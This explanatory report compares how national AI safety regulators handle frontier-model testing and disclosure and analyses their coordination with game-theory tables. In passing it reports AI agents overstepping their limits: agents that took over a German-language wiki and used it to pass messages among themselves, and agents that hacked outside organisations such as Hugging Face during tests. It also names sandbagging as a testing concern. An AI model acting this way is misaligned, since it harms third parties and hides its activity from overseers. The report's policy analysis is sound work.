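# How national AI safety regulators with different testing and disclosure rules agree on common standards

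## Who are the national AI safety regulators, and why would they want a common standard?

National AI safety regulators, in the broad sense, are the public bodies that test the most advanced AI models or enforce rules on the companies that build them. Many are AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. Most of these institutes are not regulators in the strict sense, because they have no legal power to compel or punish developers. The United Kingdom's institute came first, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes it as the model for later bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The European Union instead passed a law, the AI Act, and made an AI Office inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for enforcing it on the makers of general-purpose models.

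Most of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which ten members launched in November 2024 under an earlier name. They want test results they can compare across borders, but they differ on what developers must test, who should carry out the tests and what developers must disclose.

### Frontier models, evaluations and disclosure

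A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. One example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which the US developer OpenAI had on the European market in mid-2026. EU law uses a similar category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission associates systemic risk with the most advanced models at any given time, plus any others with an equivalent impact.

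Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check in advance. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so governments use the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy for capability, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Belfield put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but below the 10²⁶ threshold that Belfield saw emerging as the usual trigger for extra scrutiny. The same model can therefore be subject to one government's rules but not another's.

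An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. For example, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the protections around Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help the two companies strengthen them. Testers call this deliberate attack red-teaming. Its results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for example through better prompts or tools. A tester who does this badly may report that a dangerous model is harmless, so two governments can test the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions.

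Disclosure means giving test methods, results or incident reports to a regulator, other regulators or the public, and a disclosure duty makes some of this compulsory. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI filed such a report in 2026, after researchers found that its agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, producing roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another.

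The case also showed how much a reporting duty can leave unclear. The incident happened in the spring, OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary rulebook that OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Neither deadline clearly covers a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

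### Testing by consent and testing by law

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments should test models themselves because developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency, and because only governments hold the sensitive knowledge that national-security tests require. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute offered its results as early warnings, did not label models "safe" or "unsafe", and left release decisions to developers. The UK government has since renamed the body the AI Security Institute and moved it into the Cabinet Office, but its work with Anthropic and OpenAI remains voluntary. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement with developers. NIST, the federal standards agency, reports that these agreements allow CAISI to evaluate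 models before and after release.

South Korea's institute has been the most explicit about its role. When it signed a cooperation agreement with its Canadian counterpart in July 2026, its director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, said that it saw itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). The comparison suggests that the institute offers guidance but cannot give orders.

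Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets binding baseline obligations on safety, transparency and user protection, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean institute's job under that law as researching and analysing risks and cooperating with others. An understanding between a foreign government and the institute is therefore an understanding with Korea's testers, and it does not change Korean law.

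The EU AI Office can compel. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model when a provider's information is insufficient, or in order to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may demand access, including to source code, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out how far such a demand can go:

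- It can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to every level of access that the provider's own employees have.
- The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.
- In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

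These powers date only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves compulsion for cases where dialogue falls short. Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, in late August. One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

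By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act reaches that far, so the limit of the EU's power is still unsettled. The institutes clearly have less power, since a developer may decline their requests without a legal penalty.

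### Three reasons to agree

National AI safety regulators have to deal with models and incidents that cross borders. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is American, but its provider has duties under EU law because the model is available in Europe. The wiki incident involved a US company's agents on a German-language site. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, both had already briefed the European Commission, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials in Ottawa or Seoul would have found that information about as useful. But a briefing to one government does not automatically reach the others, and even if it does, they may record incidents in different terms.

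The second reason for a common standard is to reduce duplicate testing. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each reported work on their safeguards with both the UK and the US institutes. Those two governments were working in partnership, but if a dozen governments arrived separately, each with its own method, a developer would have to arrange access a dozen times and the results would still not be comparable. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also argues that separate methods hinder comparison and collective learning, and that shared ones reduce duplication. Some repetition is useful, since a second team may elicit a dangerous ability that the first team missed. The case for a common standard is stronger where repetition adds work but no new information.

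A government can also want common rules to help its exporters, whatever it thinks about the risks. When his institute opened in November 2024, Kim promised to keep obstacles out of the way of Korean AI companies going abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. He also hoped that Korea's law would be compatible with the EU's.

The third reason is the fear that firms will favour the most lenient jurisdiction. Suppose one state requires months of testing and its neighbour requires none. A developer can save time and money by building or releasing its model in the neighbouring state, and the strict state then loses the investment while its citizens may still face the risk. Each government that anticipates this has a motive to keep its own rules light, even if no company ever moves. Belfield expects the institutions governments have built to create pressure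 to close loopholes, harmonise standards and prevent free-riding, in which a state benefits from other states' safety efforts without contributing.

This third argument has the least direct evidence behind it, and the EU's law weakens it in one respect. Duties under Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters, so a company could not avoid them by moving its head office. It would have to delay or give up its European release. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal research model that it had never released, and The Next Web identified this as a gap in the reporting duty. Differences between home jurisdictions probably matter most before release, when foreign regulators have no product to regulate.

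### Forms of coordination, from loosest to tightest

One way governments can coordinate is through a joint standard, a single text on testing or disclosure that several states agree to apply or recommend. Some useful cooperation happens without one.

| Form | What the members agree to do | What each member still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | Tell one another how they test | All of its own tests and rules |
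| Joint tests | Run the same test together and compare results | What to do about the results |
| Shared guide | Recommend one written method | Whether to follow it |
| Floor | Require at least a stated minimum | How much more to demand |
| Mutual recognition | Accept another member's results or approvals instead of repeating the work | How it tests the models that come to it first |
| One uniform rule | Apply identical requirements | How to enforce them |
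| Common body | Hand testing or enforcement to a shared institution | Matters outside that institution's remit |

The agreement between Canada and Korea is one of the looser ones. The two countries' institutes will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, consult regularly, and support compatible international guidelines. The agreement places no obligation on any developer.

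The AI Act is one of the tighter arrangements. It combines a uniform rule with a common body, but only for states that already share a legal order. Christoph contrasts it with the EU's data-protection law, which is enforced by 27 national authorities, some with too few resources and inconsistent results. Outside the EU, a common body exists only as a proposal. Belfield sketches an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise and monitor national rules. Only states with certified rules could import the most advanced AI chips, which would make the arrangement a club, meaning a coalition whose members get a benefit denied to outsiders.

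The table roughly ranks the arrangements by how closely members bind themselves, not by how much they require of developers. Under mutual recognition, members accept one another's results, which saves work at little risk if they have first agreed on a minimum standard. Without one, a developer can take its model to whichever member requires least, and the others have promised to accept the result. A uniform rule prevents this, but it also stops a stricter member from requiring more. Closer coordination can therefore leave some governments with lighter tests than they had before.

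### Two meanings of "weakest member"

People who doubt joint standards often say that a group can move only as far as its weakest member. The weakest member could be either the one that wants the lightest requirements, or the one with the fewest staff, the least computing power or the poorest access to models for testing.

Kim has encountered differences both in what governments want and in what they can do. In The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, published in early 2025, he described a sharp difference between the positions of the United States, home to many AI companies, and European countries, which put more weight on protecting users. Earlier coverage of his institute's opening contrasted the UK institute's 130 staff with Korea's more limited workforce.

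A regulator can rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. The EU AI Office has some of the most far-reaching legal powers over frontier models anywhere, but Christoph judges it significantly under-resourced for its task. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Conversely, a government that hosts the leading developers may have excellent access to their models but want to impose few obligations on them.

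The least demanding and least capable members need different remedies. To move the least demanding member, the others have to bargain. They can offer it something, put it at a disadvantage for staying out, or go ahead without it. The least capable member needs money, computing power, trained people and shared tools. Kim told the regulatory news service MLex that Korea's institute planned to spend part of a sharp increase in its 2026 funding on testing capacity. Such funding would do little to persuade a government that thinks mandatory tests hold back its industry, and negotiating concessions would not give an institute the engineers it needs.

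A regulator that lacks the staff to carry out a demanding test has good reason to oppose a standard that requires it, and its objection can be hard to distinguish from one of principle. Help with resources could change its vote. Where the objection is one of principle, the outcome depends on the bargain. The question is then whether the standard settles at what the least demanding regulator will accept, and whether regulators can build their coalition to prevent that.

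## Where do the members differ on testing and disclosure?

Most members of the Network have no national law requiring frontier developers to test their models. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU and South Korea have binding rules, and the EU's apply in France. The other seven rely mainly on voluntary cooperation, although some US states have passed laws.

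The table compares the ten members with China, the most important government outside the Network. The rows for the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan are current to late 2026, and the others to early 2026.

| Government | Legal power over frontier developers | Testing voluntary or required | Who tests | When | Which risks | What goes to the state | What goes to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
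| European Union | AI Office can demand access, restrict a model and fine | Required | Developer and outside evaluators; AI Office if it chooses | Before and after release | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Safety framework, model report, incident reports | Summary of training data; safety summaries where necessary |
| United States | No federal power to require tests; some states can fine | Voluntary | CAISI, the National Security Agency, auditors hired by companies | Before and after release | Cyber, biological, chemical | Model access by agreement; incident reports to some states | Selected findings; safety frameworks under California law |
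| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary | AI Security Institute | Before and after release | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control | Model access by agreement | Selected results and test software |
| Japan | Investigation and advice, no fines | Voluntary | Mainly developers, with guides from Japan's institute | No fixed point | Broad, including misuse and violations of rights | Cooperation on request | Voluntary company reports |
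| Australia | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary | Australian institute, with partners | No fixed point | Broad | Information by agreement | Guidance and research |
| Canada | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary | Canadian institute, with research partners | No fixed point | Broad | Information by agreement | Research |
| France | EU law, which the AI Office enforces | Required under EU law | As in the EU; a national institute adds research | As in the EU | As in the EU, with a stress on national security | As in the EU | As in the EU, plus research |
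| Kenya | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary | No established frontier-testing body | No fixed point | Broad | No specific duty | National strategy |
| Singapore | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary | Companies, outside testers and Singapore's institute | Mostly before an application goes into use | Unreliable output, data leaks, failures across languages | No specific duty | Test guides and toolkits |
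| South Korea | Ministry can investigate, order corrections and fine | Risk assessment required for the largest models | Developer | Throughout the model's life | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Results of the developer's risk management | Notice that a product uses AI |
| China (outside the Network) | Regulator can refuse registration or suspend a service | Required for public services | Developer or outside tester; regulator checks | Before release | Mainly illegal and political content, discrimination, privacy | Security assessment and test questions | List of registered services; labels on AI-made content |

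South Korea looks closest to the EU in the table, but its rules cover fewer models and its penalties are light. Its safety duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

China is stricter than most members about requiring developers to test. A company must assess the security of a generative AI service and register it before offering it to the Chinese public. However, the binding tests mainly cover the service's output to users. Chinese guidance covers loss of control and help with weapons, the dangers the British and American institutes focus on, in a non-binding framework. A Chinese approval and a British test report on the same model would therefore cover largely different risks.

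### The European Union puts the duty on the developer

A provider covered by Article 55 of the AI Act must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The evaluations must follow state-of-the-art methods and include adversarial tests, but the Act does not name particular tests or set a pass mark.

Much of the missing detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that stays out has to satisfy the AI Office by other means. Signatories to the Code's Safety and Security chapter must examine four risks in particular:

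- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The company writes down in advance what level of each risk it would accept, then measures the model against those criteria. Two signatories can therefore test their models equally carefully and still accept different levels of risk.

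Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the ability being tested, not a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. Testers must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability in tests. The appendix also covers the effectiveness of safeguards and the staff, time, computing power and model access that the testing team needs.

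It also calls for independent outside evaluators in addition to the company's own team. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators remain scarce.

The results go mainly to the AI Office. A signatory sends it a safety framework, which sets out the company's general procedures, and a model report, which explains the tests and the decision to release a particular model. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market. The company publishes a summary of each document only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the data used in training.

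Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and run its own tests on a model, and it can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer does not need the AI Office's approval before an ordinary release, so these rules do not amount to a licensing requirement.

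Verification is the weak point. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, warning that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. The organisations want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission had already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents, but checking whether a company has properly elicited a model's capabilities takes different skills.

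### The United States tests by agreement and keeps part of the method secret

CAISI's mandate is to help industry and protect national security. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help companies with voluntary standards. NIST says CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. CAISI cannot require tests, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that it has no permanent legal standing.

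CAISI nevertheless has access that many regulators would want. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so it can test whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if an attacker got around its refusal. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

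The centre's capacity is less secure. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregated news report, puts the centre's annual funding at $10 million. According to the report, the centre has a new name and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its regular assessments. If that is right, the US government could still be testing models while other governments and the public learn less about the results.

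CAISI's guide to testing, NIST AI 800-2, deals with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the guide as a draft for voluntary use, open for comment until 31 March 2026. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Much of this overlaps with the EU's Appendix 3. However, developers can ignore the American guide without legal consequences, while those that test badly in Europe risk breaching the AI Act.

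A separate federal process covers advanced cyber abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The process works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber abilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
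2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

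Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process as the basis for a mandatory licence. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, one of the four risks that the EU's Code singles out.

The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework in early August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In a letter dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

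Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed cyber test could serve as a manual for attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more narrowly that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. They could check the work without making the benchmark public, though this would take some extra time.

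Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the findings. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and they want the committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

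The accord leaves the choice of testing method to the companies, and the signatories will meet to work out standards among themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. An auditor could also confirm that a company's alarms work as intended but never measure what the model can do. The accord could therefore improve a company's internal discipline without giving foreign regulators results to compare.

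State law imposes requirements that federal law does not, though mostly for disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These companies must publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

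California lets developers decide how to test but requires them to tell the public what they have decided. It does not prescribe a particular test or send state officials to run one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of the Californian model but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers.

### Britain and Japan rely on cooperation in different ways

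The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers, but the country has no frontier AI law. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. The institute therefore depends on agreements with companies about which version of a model it will see, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. If a company offers three days with a finished product instead of three weeks with a version without safeguards, the institute can complain or decline to vouch for the result, but it cannot go to court for better access.

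Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get testing from experts with access to sensitive security knowledge, and refusing might look bad or make binding law more likely. The institute publishes selected results and withholds details that would help an attacker. It has also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that other governments can repeat a test without rebuilding the tools. At a meeting on AI security that France hosted in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to Libnanews (2026). He also planned to give AI a prominent place in Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

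Japan's AI law, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies, is mainly meant to promote the technology. The Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, calls on companies to cooperate with government policy. It allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and to give advice. It does not impose fines or require companies to submit frontier models for testing. Japan's institute publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming, and companies can describe their safety practices publicly through a reporting scheme that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023.

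Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi defended this flexibility at the November meeting. According to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), she said that countries share the goal of making frontier AI safe but may pursue it in different ways, including how they supervise models. She also named loss of control as a security challenge. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* reports that she wanted further international discussion of how to support innovation while dealing with risks.

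Japan did not join the text from the meeting, which supported independent assessments and better incident reporting. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge a particular approach. ASCII.jp also quotes Takaichi as saying that Japan was reviewing its AI law. Japan's position is much easier to reconcile with shared test methods and joint risk assessment than with a uniform rule on supervision.

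### Where the differences come from

Where the developers are based explains part of the pattern. A government that hosts leading AI companies loses more if rules slow them down, and those companies have direct access to its officials. The history of Executive Order 14409 fits this account. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft called for 90 days of access, whereas the signed order calls for about a month. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites Craig McDonogh, founder of the firm Ethicore Advisors, who said that Trump delayed the stricter version after pushback from industry. That is one outside observer's account of the motive, but the shorter access period is clear from the texts.

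California fits this explanation poorly, because it passed a binding disclosure law even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. Home industry probably affects the form of the rules as well as their strength. Publishing a framework it has already written burdens a company far less than waiting for a government to finish a test.

Legal tradition also matters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that Europe regulates in advance, while similar protections reach America through court cases and state law. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, compares Europe's first information requests under the AI Act with Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. The settlement shows that American law can impose serious obligations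 without a new regulator. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and pre-release tests are meant to find dangers before then.

The US and the EU also disagree partly on principle, and the US has made its preference against new AI rules part of its foreign policy. Days before Virkkunen's remarks, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

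The role of security services helps explain why some governments test in secret. The United States gives its intelligence agency the decisive role on cyber abilities, and France places its institute under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. The EU treaties, by contrast, leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office works through market law and normally produces reports, requests and fines. An intelligence agency can use secret knowledge of real attacks in a test, but it may be unable to show the test to an ally, let alone a competitor's regulator.

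### What the public wants

Public opinion could explain the rest if citizens in lenient countries preferred lenient rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested public preferences with a survey experiment in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 from each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

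The researchers used a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature alone. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed people's choices.

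Safety had the largest effect. Across the seven countries, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. This difference understates the preference for safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety an estimated 60% of the time. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety.

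The averages hide some differences that bear on a joint standard:

- **Safety:** The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).
- **Who makes the rules:** Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.
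- **International rules:** Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured them. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

Public demand does not easily explain Washington's light federal rules, because Americans in these results preferred safety and government authority, much as Germans and Britons did. Public opinion is more consistent with the reluctance of both leading AI powers to accept international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. Officials and executives may therefore hear a different balance of opinion from that of the general public.

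The experiment is limited evidence about the Network. Respondents had two options on each question, and choosing safety had no downside, such as a later release or a higher cost. They did not choose between classified and published benchmarks, or between 30-day and 90-day tests. The results are stronger evidence of a general preference for safety than of support for any particular testing rule.

### Method, strictness and openness

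Differences of method are about how to measure the same thing. Two institutes may use different benchmarks, put different amounts of effort into elicitation, or disagree about how many runs they need before trusting a score. Often one careful test could satisfy both. The EU's Appendix 3 does not stop a developer from following NIST AI 800-2 when running a benchmark. The Network's guide already refers to the NIST document for advice on testing AI agents (NAAIMES, 2026).

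Differences in strictness are about which models a rule covers, which risks a developer must examine, whether it must do so before release, and how large the penalty is for refusing. The EU and Japan could agree on every technical detail of a cyber test and still disagree about whether a company must run it. More research would not settle that disagreement, because it depends on how each government weighs safety against cost and innovation.

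Members differ on who gets to see the method and the results. The EU obtains detailed reports from developers but requires only limited publication, while California obtains less detail but makes more of it public. The member with the least demanding testing rules may not have the least demanding disclosure rules, so negotiators would need to compare the two separately.

Some disputes fall under more than one heading. NIST's new evaluation programme keeps its test data hidden from models before testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This protects the test, because a model that has already seen the questions may remember the answers. NIST could still publish how it built and scored such a test. The NSA's benchmark is harder to place, because its threshold is classified too. A regulator in Ottawa or Tokyo cannot tell from public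 evidence whether it is the most demanding cyber test any government runs or an easy one to pass.

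## Is the obstacle free-riding, mistrust or a dispute over whose method to use?

Governments that all want comparable tests can still fail to agree. Each may want its own method adopted, hope that the others will bear the cost of strict testing, or be willing to test strictly but doubt that the others will. These problems need different remedies, although people often call all three coordination problems. Inspections, for example, would do little for two states that disagree only about whose test to use, because both would keep to a common test once they had chosen it.

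Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps distinguish these problems. In the tables below, two states, A and B, choose at the same time. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented for illustration. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Two test methods and one common choice

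Suppose A's institute has built its tools and trained its staff around method X, and B's institute has done the same with method Y. Both would still gain from a common method.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both use X and one in which both use Y. Once both use X, B may still wish they had picked Y, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 1, so the agreement holds without enforcement. The difficulty is reaching agreement in the first place, because if A insists on X and B insists on Y, each gets only 1. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic scenarios, also treats standard-setting as this type of game.

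In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied disputes over broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation. He found that the main obstacle was disagreement over which of several mutually beneficial deals to choose, and that relative power largely explained the outcome. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, and the rules changed as power shifted. They created none for broadcasting or satellite observation, where some states had much more power than others and states disagreed on basic principles.

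In negotiations over AI testing, a government's power could come from its access to unreleased models, the size of its market or the quality of its tools. A government that can already test the leading models loses less while talks continue, so it can wait longer. Its method could become the common one even if a rival method measures dangerous abilities better. Britain has taken a different approach by releasing its testing software for free, which makes its method cheaper for others to adopt.

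How long an agreement will last also affects the bargaining. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models a negotiation in two stages. Two states first hold out for the deals they prefer, losing the benefits of cooperation until one accepts the other's deal. They then have to keep the agreement even though each could gain by cheating. Earlier scholars argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because each can punish cheating later. Fearon accepts this but adds that a long future also makes the better deal worth more, so both states bargain harder.

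If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay in his model is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the values of the better and worse deals to the first state, r is the rate at which both states discount future benefits, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs of going without a deal. In Fearon's example x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the states have about a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. If they care more about the future and discount it at only 5%, the expected delay doubles to two years and the chance of a deal in the first year falls to about 39%.

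The result is less certain when states can offer compromises, because some bargaining models then predict immediate agreement and others still predict long delays. Regulators often can compromise, for example by reporting a result under both methods for a year. Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a short time. A test protocol that expires after two years should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent one. The pace of AI development also gives regulators a technical reason to set an expiry date.

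### Strict tests that protect everyone

A state that requires strict testing spends time and money and may lose investment, but other states can also benefit from the added safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) warns that free-riding may lead both countries and companies to invest too little in safety. Suppose that when one of two states tests strictly, it gives up 3 units of value and each state gains 2. Each state is then 1 unit better off not testing, whatever the other does, although both would gain 1 unit if both tested.

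| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

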